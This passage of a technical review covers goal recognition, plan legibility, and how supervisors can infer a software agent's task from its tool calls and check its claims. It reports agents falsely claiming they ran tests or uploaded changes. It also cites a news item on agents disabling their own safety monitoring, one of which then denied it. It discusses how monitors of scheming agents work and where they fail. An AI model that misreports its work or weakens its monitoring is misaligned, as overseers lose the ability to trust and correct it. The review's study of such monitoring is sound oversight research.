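$$\text{woe}(g)=\log\left(\frac{P(g\mid O)}{1-P(g\mid O)}\cdot\frac{1-P(g)}{P(g)}\right).$$

A positive weight is evidence for the goal, and a negative weight is evidence against it. On the small grid, with the 2010 observer and natural logarithms, one move left gives a weight of 1.4 for A and -1.4 for B. One move up gives 0 for both.

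The formula adds up all the evidence so far, so the program can highlight the wrong action. If the agent goes left twice and then up four times, the weight for A is 1.4 after the first move and 3.3 after every later one. A program that selects the action with the highest weight can't distinguish the informative second move from the four moves up, which add no evidence. In the paper's driving example, the weight for a supermarket rises from 0.26 to 0.51 at the fifth observation and to 0.64 at the sixth. The program highlights the sixth, although the fifth changed the weight more. The program avoids this problem for evidence against a goal by looking for the largest drop.

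The 2025 study tested whether such evidence helps people in maritime surveillance. The 275 participants looked at six images of a ship's route, estimated the probability of each of three destinations, and decided whether the coast guard should intervene. A planner-based recogniser assisted them, but the researchers set up the tasks so that it was right only half the time. One group saw the recogniser's predicted goal with an explanation, another saw the probability of every goal with an explanation, and the third saw only the strongest evidence for and against each goal, without a prediction.

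The table compares the third group's accuracy with that of the other two across all 12 decisions, two for each image.

| Evidence for and against each goal, compared with | Significantly better | No significant difference | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| one predicted goal, with explanation | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| probabilities of all goals, with explanation | 3 | 9 | 0 |

The paper concludes that showing evidence for and against each goal improves decisions in complex scenarios. This held in some of those scenarios, mainly when participants had to judge the destination, but the overall results are mixed. The other two groups also received explanations based on weight of evidence, so the study compares ways of presenting it and does not show how much it helps compared with no explanation.

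People who judged destinations from the evidence alone were less likely to follow the recogniser when it was wrong, but more likely to err when it was right. This could explain why they did worse than the predicted-goal group in the first three scenarios and better in the last three. Alshehri and colleagues attribute the pattern mostly to the scenarios' difficulty, but it would also appear if the recogniser had been right in the first three and wrong in the last three.

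People who saw probabilities took about 15% longer to finish than people who saw the evidence. The evidence group was no faster than the predicted-goal group and found the explanations less satisfying.

### Language models as goal recognisers

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the same information as a planner-based recogniser: a PDDL domain, the starting state, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions. The models had no examples or special training. They had to assign each goal a probability, list the most likely goal, or goals if tied, and then explain their reasoning.

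The domains were block stacking, a campus, deliveries by truck, and robots moving containers at a dock. The experiment used 429 problems at each level of partial observation and 163 with every action visible. An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was among the tied goals. The table gives averages over the four domains, with Pereira and colleagues' landmark method for comparison.

| Recogniser | Accuracy, 10% of actions seen | 30% | 50% | 100% | Goals listed, 10% seen | Precision, 10% seen | Precision, 100% seen |
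|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 45% | 59% | 69% | 99% | 1.3 | 39% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 69% | 77% | 97% | 4.9 | 28% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 37% | 45% | 79% | 4.6 | 15% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 32% | 36% | 45% | 4.1 | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 7% | 25% | 0.1 | 3% | 24% |

Accuracy alone overstates how well some of the models did, because a model that listed every goal would always be right. In the block-stacking problems, GPT-OSS-20B listed an average of 6.6 of about 20 goals when given 10% of the actions. Choosing that many at random would include the true goal about a third of the time. The model's lists included it 63% of the time, so the model used the evidence, but an observer would still have had several goals to choose from.

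Precision corrects for this by dividing each correct answer by the number of goals listed, which gives the chance that a goal picked at random from the model's list is right. By this measure, the landmark method was clearly ahead when 10% of the actions were visible, and GPT-OSS-20B was slightly ahead when all of them were.

GPT-4o's precision doubled from 16% to 32% with additional evidence, because it was right just as often while listing fewer goals. It seems to have used some of the evidence, though far less than the other recognisers did. Gusmão and colleagues instead describe its accuracy as flat and conclude that it failed to use the additional evidence.

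The models' explanations contained several kinds of error:

- GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores. In one case, it wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did. It also tended to favour the first goal in the list.
- GPT-5.4 reasoned better about missing actions but often settled on one goal too early. In one problem with every action visible, it worked out the final stack of blocks incorrectly.
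- GPT-OSS-20B compared the state after the observed actions with each goal. This worked well when it saw the whole plan, but with actions missing it sometimes mistook a halfway state for the final one.
- Qwen 3.5-9B often returned nothing, or rejected the observed actions as impossible.

Some of these errors may come from the prompt, which did not explain that actions could be missing from the middle of the sequence. Some sequences would appear impossible if taken as complete. That omission can't explain the errors made when the whole plan was visible. GPT-5.4 was then right only 54% of the time in the dock domain, where plans averaged 52 actions.

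How much each model reasoned before answering may also have mattered. The prompt asked for scores first so that the written explanation couldn't influence them. But GPT-OSS-20B produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens, or pieces of words, per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. It probably worked through the problem before giving scores, which could be why a small model did better than a much stronger one. Gusmão and colleagues didn't test a prompt that asks for reasoning first, leaving that to future work.

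The figures date from May 2026, and newer models have since come out. They also provide little evidence about legible plans, because the agents weren't trying to reveal their goals and the visible actions were a random selection from the whole plan. A test of legibility would show the model the first few actions and measure how soon it identified the goal.

### Can a language model stand in for a person?

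To make its actions understandable to people, a planner could use a language model to predict how a person would interpret them. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with 20 written situations from five domains, each with one question about whether an observer would find a plan explicable, legible, predictable or obfuscating. In one situation, a robot with one possible destination to the left and another to the right picks up a block and steps left. The plan is legible because the step fits only one destination.

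The researchers gave the same situations to 100 people, 20 per domain, and to the September 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 answered correctly about as often as people did. People mostly agreed with its explanations, with average ratings of 4.2 out of 5 for legible plans and 4.1 for obfuscating ones.

GPT-4 did much worse when the researchers added one sentence saying that the human observer could not see the robot. This made "can't say" the right answer, but GPT-4 gave it in only 1 of the 20 situations. It also made more mistakes when the description mentioned an irrelevant label on the robot. The first error is serious for a planner because GPT-4 would classify an action as a clear signal to someone who couldn't see it.

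Verma and colleagues also showed 20 other people a video of a real robot doing the block task. When they blurred the robot, 75% answered "can't say" and 25% answered "no". A version of GPT-4 that accepts images responded that it could not see the robot acting, but still answered the legibility question incorrectly.

The comparison somewhat favours people. They watched a blurred video and so could not see the robot themselves, while GPT-4 was given a written description of exactly what the robot did and had to set it aside. The researchers also asked GPT-4 each question ten times and found that its answers changed, but they report the result for the highest randomness setting, where some inconsistency is expected.

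The models in this study are now about three years old, and later ones may handle the missing-view question correctly. Even then, a model that is good at recognising goals could be a poor substitute for a person. To predict what people will believe, it would also have to reproduce their preference for easy goals, their reaction to pauses and their suspicion of odd routes. Verma and colleagues' yes-or-no questions don't test this. A better test would have a model predict the probabilities people assign to each goal after each action, using data such as Zhang and colleagues' Sokoban judgements.

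## Can a software agent's tool calls be read as a plan?

Many software agents are now language models that act by making tool calls, which are requests to other programs or services. Each call has a name, such as "search mail", and arguments, such as the words to search for. The program returns a result, the model chooses its next call, and a log records the sequence. A supervisor who tries to infer the agent's goal from the first few calls faces a goal recognition problem much like those on the grid.

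### From tool calls to a planning problem

The parts of a classical planning problem have fairly natural counterparts in a software agent, but each comes with a difficulty.

| Planning term | Counterpart | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Action | a tool call with its arguments | arguments can be any text |
| Preconditions and effects | a tool contract | most tools come without one |
| Observed actions | the log | one call can run a whole program |
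| Candidate goals | tasks a user might request | the list may be incomplete |
| Cost | number of calls, time, money or tokens | the agent may not be minimising any of these |

In *GIST-CMTF*, Babu and Shukla (2026) give each tool a contract that lists the facts that must be true before a call and the facts that become true afterwards. The contract also includes a description of the tool and, optionally, a cost and risk level. They compare this with how PDDL describes actions.

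Some of these facts concern what the agent knows, such as "event details found". Classical planning doesn't need them because it assumes a fully known world, but an office assistant searches the mail because it doesn't know what is there. Treating "message found" as a fact lets a planner include the search in a plan. However, the planner still can't know what the message will say. If the message says the meeting is off, the agent should stop, and a plan computed in advance won't include that.

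The contracts also leave out facts that a tool makes false. Under its contract, deleting a message produces the fact "message deleted" but doesn't make "message available" false. A planner that relied on these contracts alone could plan to delete a message and then reply to it.

### An office assistant with three tasks

Suppose an office assistant has three possible tasks, all equally likely beforehand, and every call costs 1.

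| Task | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Book a meeting | search mail, read mail, list calendar, create event | 4 |
| Send a reply | search mail, read mail, send | 3 |
| File an expense | search mail, read mail, file | 3 |

The assistant has to search before it can read a message, and it has to read the message before the last call of any task. It must list the calendar before it creates an event, but it can do so at any earlier point. It can therefore book a meeting in three equally short ways.

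If the assistant searches the mail first, Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 observer gives each task a probability of 0.33, because all three tasks need that call. If the assistant lists the calendar first, the plan cost of the reply task rises from 3 to 4, so $\Delta=1$ and, with $\beta=1$, the likelihood of that call given the reply task is $1/(1+e)\approx0.27$. The likelihood is the same for the expense task.

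For the meeting, the calendar call is a landmark. No plan books a meeting without it, so the cost of avoiding it is infinite:

$$\Delta = 4-\infty=-\infty, \qquad P(O\mid\text{meeting})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\infty}}=1.$$

The likelihood of 1 means that an agent booking a meeting is certain to list the calendar at some point. It doesn't mean that an agent listing the calendar is certain to be booking a meeting. The posterior for the meeting is

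$$\frac{1}{1+0.27+0.27}\approx0.65.$$

Listing the calendar first therefore raises the meeting from 0.33 to 0.65 without adding a call. The table follows both orders to the end.

| Order of calls | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Call 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calendar, search, read, create | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| search, read, calendar, create | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

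The fall from 0.65 to 0.48 in the first row comes from the formula; the search itself is not evidence against a meeting. After two calls, the observation is "calendar, then search", which is no longer unavoidable because searching first is also optimal for booking a meeting. $\Delta$ therefore rises to 0 and the likelihood falls to 0.5. If the observer compared the observed calls with the optimal plan overall, as Ramírez and Geffner suggested in 2009, the probability would be 0.48 after each of the first three calls.

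The shortest plans for the other two tasks are identical until the last call, so reordering the calls can't show any earlier whether the assistant is working on a reply or an expense. The worst-case distinctiveness of this small domain is 2, because an agent can make two calls, search and read, while following a shortest plan for any of the three tasks.

An observer who knew that the assistant always listed the calendar first when booking meetings could learn more than the 2010 observer does. If the first call were a search, this observer could rule out the meeting and assign the reply and the expense a probability of 0.5 each.

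### What the numbers depend on

The result depends on the contract for "create event". Many calendar programs accept a new event even if nobody has looked at the calendar. If the contract doesn't require listing the calendar first, a meeting takes only three calls, and listing the calendar is one wasted call for every task, so the posterior stays at 0.33 for each task.

Ordinary tool descriptions often don't give enough information to read an agent's tool calls as a plan. Babu and Iyer (2026) point out in *Contract2Tool* that these descriptions explain how to call a tool but not when it is appropriate or what state it leaves behind. Their program uses a language model to write contracts containing this information, based on a tool's name, description, documentation and past runs. In a test with 100 invented tools and 102 tasks, agents completed 98% of the tasks when the program's contracts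 were used to filter the tools they could see, and 99% when handwritten contracts were used.

That result suggests that people may not need to write every contract themselves, but the test was easy. The program translated its answers into a fixed vocabulary of facts, which someone would have to design for real tools. Most of the past runs were also successful, and a successful run shows what a call produced but is weaker evidence of what the call required. If an assistant always lists the calendar before creating an event, its logs look the same whether the listing is necessary or just a habit, but the observer's figure is 0.65 in one case and 0.33 in the other.

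The probability also depends on the unit of cost. If the observer measures cost in cents instead of calls, and listing the calendar costs a tenth of a cent, then with $\beta=1$ the meeting's probability after the calendar call is 0.51. If the observer counts tokens and the call uses 100 of them, the same formula gives a probability of almost 1. Whoever uses the formula has to choose $\beta$ to suit the unit, ideally by checking how often the agent makes unnecessary calls.

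### Tasks that are not on the list

Gusmão and colleagues define a goal recognition problem so that the true goal is always one of the listed candidates, and the candidates' probabilities add up to one. This assumption is standard in the field and reasonable when a researcher has set the problem, but a user can ask an office assistant for almost anything, so the true goal may not be on the list.

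Suppose the user only wants to know which afternoons are free. The assistant lists the calendar, and the observer with three candidate tasks gives the meeting a probability of 0.65. If "report free time" were also a candidate, the calendar call would be a landmark for that task too. The meeting and the report would then each get 0.39, and the other two tasks 0.11 each. The observer is more confident in the meeting only because its candidates don't include the user's actual task.

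The posterior can also fail to show that the assistant is pursuing an unlisted task. If the assistant starts by downloading the user's contacts, which none of the three tasks requires, the call adds 1 to the cost of each task, so the posterior is 0.33 for each, the same as after an ordinary mail search.

The likelihoods do differ, at 1 for each task after the mail search and 0.27 after the contacts download. A monitor could check them before scaling them to add up to 1, and report when no listed task explains the call well. This would produce some false alarms, since a mistaken or repeated call also lowers every likelihood. Adding an "other task" option to the list doesn't fully solve the problem either. A planner can't calculate plan costs for an unknown task, so someone would have to guess how likely each call is under it.

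### Shared openings and informative arguments

Many office tasks begin by finding and reading something. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) describes an agent that sends an employee's passport to the personnel department. The agent searches for the employee, gets the document, looks up an address and sends an email. Other requests need some of the same calls, and the paper reports that such duplication occurs in real workloads. It proposes combining recurring sequences into a single tool to save time and money.

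In the office example, combining "search mail" and "read mail" would reduce the shared opening from two calls to one. An observer who counts calls would then seem to learn the task sooner, although the agent would do the same work before revealing it.

A tool call's arguments can distinguish tasks that start the same way. A search for "taxi receipt March" suggests an expense, while a search for "lunch on Thursday?" suggests a meeting or a reply. Planning can represent this by treating each kind of search as a separate action. If only the expense goal required a search for receipts, that search would be a landmark for the goal and would raise it to 0.65. But an agent can search for any words, and a planner can't list every possible query and its results in advance.

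Two studies measured how much the arguments add. Both used agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. In the first, *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to infer a user's request from the tool descriptions, calls and results. Without the arguments, the share of names and other specific items that the model recovered fell by 18% to 20%. When a user asked about the languages of Brazil, for example, the model could then infer only that the user was asking about some country's languages.

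In the second study, *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to infer personal attributes of invented users, such as citizenship and religion, from 4,000 agent runs. A language model that saw only tool names, descriptions and call order was right 14.5% of the time, compared with 18.0% when it guessed without any log. Adding the arguments raised its accuracy to 27.7%. Tool names could still help identify a task, since "create event" reveals much more about the current task than about the user's religion. But both studies suggest that a recogniser that ignores arguments discards much of the evidence.

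### When one call runs a program

The formalism fits worst when an agent can write and run its own code. A "run code" tool has no fixed effects, because they depend on the program the agent writes. In the office example, a single script could complete any of the three tasks, so each would take one call. Listing the calendar would no longer be necessary for a meeting, so doing it first would leave each task at a probability of 0.33.

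The log may also record too little. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran the Codex coding agent in an isolated environment and recorded the commands, file accesses and network connections of every program it started. In one task, the agent had to find fabricated references in a bibliography. It ran a piece of code that connected to the reference database Crossref 35 times to look up seven titles, and its own log recorded this as a single action.

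Recording activity at this level recovers what the ordinary log leaves out and can distinguish some tasks. Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with three different models. For each task, they compared the similarity of its three runs with that of mixed sets, which included runs from another task. Runs of the same task were more similar in 92.2% of comparisons. But the other task was always the one whose instructions differed most, so the result doesn't show whether the method could distinguish two tasks as similar as a reply and an expense.

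It also doesn't provide a planning model. To run a planner-based recogniser on these records, someone would have to state how opening a certain file or contacting a certain website contributes to each candidate goal.

### Retries and detours

Planner-based observers treat every extra action as evidence about the goal, but software agents often repeat calls for other reasons, such as a server that doesn't respond. If the office assistant lists the calendar first and has to try again, the 2010 observer lowers the meeting's probability from 0.65 to 0.53. A third attempt raises the probability to 0.56, even though the network fault behind these retries has nothing to do with the task.

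A monitor could avoid this problem by ignoring calls that returned an error. *Prefix Executability* (2026) describes a way to check an agent's calls one by one. The tool must exist, the arguments must have the right form, the preconditions must hold, and any earlier result the call refers to must be available. The state changes only when a call passes. Because many tasks can be done in several orders, the check accepts any workable order instead of comparing the calls with one correct answer. This flexibility also lets an agent list the calendar first.

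Successful calls can be unnecessary too, so an agent can finish the right task and still leave a log that no efficient plan would produce. In the bibliography task, all three runs with one of the models passed the tests. Two runs were fairly similar, but in the third the agent also searched Bing and DuckDuckGo, got nothing useful from either, and reached its answer by other means. Bühler and colleagues found unrelated activity in 18% of the tasks whose three runs all passed.

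### How goal-directed are language-model agents?

An observer can allow for random detours by lowering $\beta$, but experiments in grid worlds suggest that some of an agent's detours are not random. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model, a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from no obstacles to a full maze.

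The model chose the best move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the errors seem to come from the difficulty of the task rather than from a preference for certain directions. An observer would therefore need different values of $\beta$ for easy and hard tasks.

The researchers then added a key. When the agent needed the key to open a door, it always reached the goal, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. In another layout, the agent could choose between two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67% of runs.

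An observer who included "get the key" among the candidate goals would count some of these moves as evidence for it. That reading might be correct in one sense, because the model may have been treating the key as something to collect, but it would be a poor guide to the task the researchers had set. Similarly, a software agent might open a document because it looks important, even if the user's request doesn't require it.

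An agent can also have the right information and fail to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied 3,194 decisions by the same model on a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door. They used the model's internal activity to estimate what it represented about its position, the key and the door, and used its moves to infer how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the value the agent loses by not choosing the best move according to these two estimates.

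The average gap between the model's moves and the estimates fell from 0.47 when the model had to answer at once to 0.27 after it had reasoned. In three cases the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into it. An observer who assumes that each action reflects what the agent knows and wants would misread such a move.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted the model's behaviour poorly. In states the researchers had held back, these values predicted only 45% of the moves the model made after reasoning, while guessing among four moves would be right about 25% of the time. This is also a warning for goal recognition, because it shows that an agent's preferences can be hard to recover from its actions even on a small, fully visible grid.

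Both studies used one model that is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and in the second study the model did not see its own previous moves. Stronger agents probably make fewer such errors. The results still show that an observer should measure a particular agent's behavior before assuming that it acts efficiently.

### Inferring the goal from the request

Babu and Shukla use tool contracts to solve a related problem. Before the agent makes any calls, their program infers the goal from the user's request, and then it shows the agent only the next tool that the goal requires. If the request is vague, such as "take care of this email", the most likely goal may be wrong, and the agent could delete a message that the user wanted to answer.

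To avoid this, the program lists possible goals with a confidence for each. If the top goal's confidence is too low, or too close to the second's, the program can only ask the user. MacNally and colleagues' stopping rule for transparent plans also requires the true goal to have a clear lead, but their agent creates that lead through its actions.

The researchers tested six ways of choosing which tools to show an agent, using seven models and 120 tasks. The table compares the new method with one that always acts on the most likely goal and one that shows the agent all 32 tools.

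| Measure | Ask when unclear | Always use the likeliest goal | Show all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 97.0% | 80.1% | 53.5% |
| Tasks completed, ambiguous requests | 97.5% | 52.9% | 71.4% |
| Completed a different goal instead | 2.5% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Tasks completed, Claude Opus 4.8 only | 100% | 88.3% | 97.5% |

Asking the user a question clearly helped when requests were ambiguous, but the program also asked unnecessary questions in 16.8% of runs with clear requests. Restricting the tools was less useful for the strongest model than the averages suggest. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 97.5% of tasks with every tool visible and did worse when restricted to the tools for the likeliest goal. The tests also used simulated tools and a fixed list of candidate goals, and they assumed that asking the user supplies the missing information. Real users may give vague answers or want something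 that isn't on the list.

An agent controlled this way should leave an unusually readable log, because it can follow only a short path to the accepted goal. But the filter showed the agent an average of one tool at a time, so the agent could hardly choose the order of its calls. A developer who wanted the agent to list the calendar first to help an observer would have to build that preference into the filter.

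*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), which introduced this kind of filtering, warns that showing only the next necessary tool may be too restrictive when a tool fails or the current state is uncertain. It suggests adding a few recovery tools in those cases. The extra tools would give the agent more freedom and make its log harder to read as an efficient plan.

### Inferring tasks from complete logs

Other researchers have inferred agents' tasks from what the agents did, mostly to show that logs can expose private information. They use language models to interpret the meaning of the evidence, without a planner or a list of goals.

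Yao and colleagues' program interprets each call separately, using the tool's description, the arguments and the result, then combines these interpretations into one statement of what the user wanted. They tested it on ToolACE, a collection of computer-generated conversations, 1,043 of which include tool calls. Other language models judged that 73% to 86% of the statements matched the original request, depending on which model made the inferences.

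These figures are encouraging, but some of the requests may have been easy. When a request needs only one call, describing that call almost restates the request. The program also had every call and its result, so the test doesn't show how early it could have identified the task.

An observer may be able to infer what a user asked an agent to do without seeing its tool calls. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied agents that answer questions by searching the web. Their observer, such as an internet provider, could see which sites the agent visited, when, and how much data it received, but not the pages' contents. A language model reconstructed the user's request using this data and five examples from other requests.

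On one set of 20 test requests, the reconstructions scored 0.77 out of 1 for having the same purpose as the original requests and 0.74 for needing the same kind of source. They scored only 0.52 for referring to the same things, so the model usually recovered the general task better than its details. On another set, the first two scores were about 0.6. GPT-4 assigned these scores, and some of the agreement on purpose could be chance, since many research requests have a purpose as broad as "learn" or "compare".

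These agents visited 70 to 140 sites per request, and many of the visits did not improve the final report. A planner-based recogniser would treat each unnecessary visit as wasted effort for every goal. But ten unnecessary visits to medical sites still suggest a medical question when the observer is a language model that can classify the sites by topic. Inefficient behaviour can therefore be informative if the observer considers what the actions are about instead of how efficient they are.

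Related work uses other kinds of trace. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how to identify an agent's behaviour from patterns in its encrypted traffic, then use that behaviour to infer attributes of its user. *Small Models, Big Results* (2025) infers a user's intent from a series of actions on a screen, using a program that summarises each action and the screen's contents. The paper describes this task as the reverse of getting an agent to carry out an instruction.

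### Where the mapping holds

Reading tool calls as a plan is most promising for an agent with a small set of tools and a known set of tasks. The tools' contracts must be accurate, and the agent must be reasonably efficient and unable to run arbitrary code. An assistant that only books meetings, sends replies and files expenses could meet these conditions. A planner could then find the calls that are landmarks for only one task and put them first where the task allows any order.

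A general coding or research agent meets few of these conditions. Its users can ask for tasks that nobody has listed, it can run a script that does many things in one call, and its task is often easier to infer from the arguments it passes than from the tools it chooses. A language model that reads the whole log seems better suited to such an agent, although there is no guarantee of how soon it will recognise the task.

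No published study appears to have tested a legible planner on tool-calling agents. A developer could in principle translate tool contracts into PDDL and use Persiani and Hellström's planner, but they focus mainly on robots working with people. The studies of tool-call logs used agents that were not trying to make their tasks clear. It is therefore still unknown whether a real agent can help a supervisor by reordering its calls, as in the calendar example.

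AI governance documents use "legibility" differently, which can obscure this gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to mean presenting an agent's planning, tool choices and intermediate reasoning in terms people can understand. It recommends summaries and explanation interfaces, but not that the agent choose more revealing calls.

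## Should a software agent show its goal through its calls or state it?

A robot across a room may have no better way to convey its goal than its movements, whereas a software agent can write "I'm booking Thursday's meeting" before it makes any calls. Supervisors should usually want that statement, but agents sometimes describe their own work incorrectly, so supervisors also need to check the statement against the calls.

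### What a sentence adds

Stating the goal takes a few tokens and changes nothing in the user's mail or calendar. A statement can also be more precise than a call. In the office example, listing the calendar first raises the probability of a meeting to 0.65 but doesn't show which meeting. The agent can also state a task that the observer hadn't listed, such as reporting which afternoons are free, and the observer can then add it to the candidates.

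*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) measured how much words help people infer a goal when they can also see the actions. In its grid game, a human character and a robot work together to collect one of four gems, some behind locked doors. The researchers showed 20 scenes from the game to 120 people. Half of the people also saw an instruction that the human character gave the robot at the start, such as a request to unlock the blue door. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the true gem.

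| Group | Before any action | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the instruction | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Saw only the actions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

The words helped most at the start, which is when a legible plan is supposed to help. By the end, the actions alone had revealed nearly as much. The instructions asked for help with keys and doors but didn't name the gem, so stating the goal directly would probably have helped more. But the researchers wrote every instruction to fit the scene, so the study doesn't show how people treat statements that may be false.

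### Are calls harder to fake than words?

Calls are a more reliable record of what happened than an agent's words, because the software that runs the agent logs them, not the agent itself. An agent can claim to have created an event when it hasn't, but a successful "create event" call means the event exists. *ReUseIt* (2025), a study of agents that use websites, found that users' trust could collapse when an agent misreported its behaviour. It suggests checking an agent's claims against page changes, screenshots and logs.

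A software agent's calls are less reliable evidence of its goal than moves on a grid. Even on a grid, an observer can see every step of a misleading plan and still draw the wrong conclusion. An action is stronger evidence of a goal when an agent with a different goal would need more effort to take it. Misleading an observer on the grid takes extra moves, but an unnecessary calendar lookup takes hardly more effort than writing a sentence.

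Creating an event or sending a message is stronger evidence of an agent's goal, because an agent with another goal would rarely do it. But these calls come at the end of each office task, too late to help a supervisor predict what the agent will do. Most calls commit an agent to very little. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, searched 355,942 tool calls from real coding sessions for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder. Only 0.3% matched, though the search covered just certain commands.

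### Checking statements against calls

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the agent's stated plan, its calls and its final report in each of these sessions. The typical session had 59 calls, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one call in eleven. Any readable summary has to leave out most calls, so the omissions matter less than whether the report's claims are true.

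The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. In one case, an agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. Other agents reported uploading changes or opening a request for review when the log contained no such call. These false reports may have been honest mistakes. The researchers chose the 99 claims for variety, so 36% is not an estimate of how often agents' claims are supported.

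A language model that checked the same claims accepted 66 of them, including 37 that the researchers had rejected. Automatic checking can therefore be too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each claimed outcome to the call that verified it, and flagging any outcome that has no such call.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them falsely denied doing so.

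A departure from the stated plan is weaker evidence of a problem than a false claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure it as

$$\text{divergence}=1-\frac{\text{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|},$$

where $P$ is the planned sequence, $L$ is the log and LCS is the length of the longest sequence that appears in both in the same order. Suppose the office assistant plans to search, read, list the calendar and create the event, but lists the calendar first. Three of the four steps are still in order, so the divergence is 0.25, although the task hasn't changed. (The study itself compared only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it would probably have missed this reordering.)

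Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average, and how far an agent diverged from its plan didn't predict whether a developer later changed the agent's code. When the plan and the calls differed, the final report tended to resemble the plan more. A supervisor should therefore compare the calls with the stated goal, and not expect the agent to follow every stated step.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why a monitor needs to check both words and calls. Mohammadi took correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent and inserted one fault into each. Some faults, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check, left the final reply unchanged. A language model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct versions of the same runs just as often. When the same model saw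 every step and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

However, when the fault was a false promise added to the reply, the model that saw every step caught only 9 of 50, even though it had the evidence. The model was small and is now old, so a current one may do better. But no model can detect a skipped check from the reply alone if the reply would have been the same with the check.

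### Does the agent's reasoning add anything?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. Whether this helps an observer seems to depend on what the observer wants to know.

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) used an agent's actions and their results to predict whether it would complete its task. At best, their program ranked a successful run above a failed one about 95% of the time. Adding the agent's reasoning barely improved the predictions, though they tested this with only one model on one benchmark.

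Reading an agent's reasoning appears to help more with inferring a goal that its calls may not reveal than with predicting whether it will succeed. Mohammadi cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which monitors that read an agent's reasoning could far outperform monitors that saw only its actions and outputs. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that reasoning helped when it revealed a side task that the calls didn't show, but its main monitors use actions alone because reasoning can be missing or unfaithful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that reasoning can be useful without being a complete account, but warns that reading it is "not a panacea".

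These findings fit the office example, where no order of calls can distinguish a reply from an expense before the last call, but a one-sentence statement of the goal can.

### A stated goal as a starting point

Ying and colleagues combine words and actions with Bayes' rule. If $u$ is the statement and $a_1,\dots,a_t$ are the actions so far, the probability of goal $g$ is

$$P(g\mid u,a_1,\dots,a_t)\;\propto\;P(g)\,P(u\mid g)\prod_{i=1}^{t}P(a_i\mid g).$$

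The first two factors give the observer's prior, which is their belief after the statement but before any action. Each action then raises or lowers that belief.

Suppose the office assistant states that it is booking a meeting. The table shows how Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 observer, with $\beta=1$, would update from different levels of trust in that statement if the other two tasks are treated as equally likely.

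| Probability of a meeting after the statement | After the assistant lists the calendar | After it instead searches, reads and sends a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 (statement ignored) | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.98 |

Making the revealing call early helps most when the observer has little trust in the statement. At 0.90, listing the calendar adds only 0.07.

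High trust also makes the observer slow to notice a mismatch. Suppose an observer starts with a probability of 0.90 that the assistant's goal is to book the meeting. The assistant then sends a reply, which booking a meeting doesn't require. With $\beta=1$, the probability only falls to 0.79, because one unnecessary call is weak evidence against a goal. With $\beta=3$, it would fall to 0.45, but either way the observer gets this evidence only after the message has been sent.

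A supervisor can avoid this delay by checking each proposed call against the stated goal. Booking a meeting takes at least four calls, or five with a reply, so the reply is one call more than the goal needs. This check works without a list of other candidate goals. The supervisor might ignore an extra call that only looks something up, but the agent should explain one that sends or deletes something before making it. Similarly, Babu and Shukla describe a version of their filter that requires more confidence in the goal before it offers the agent any tool that writes, sends, deletes or shares.

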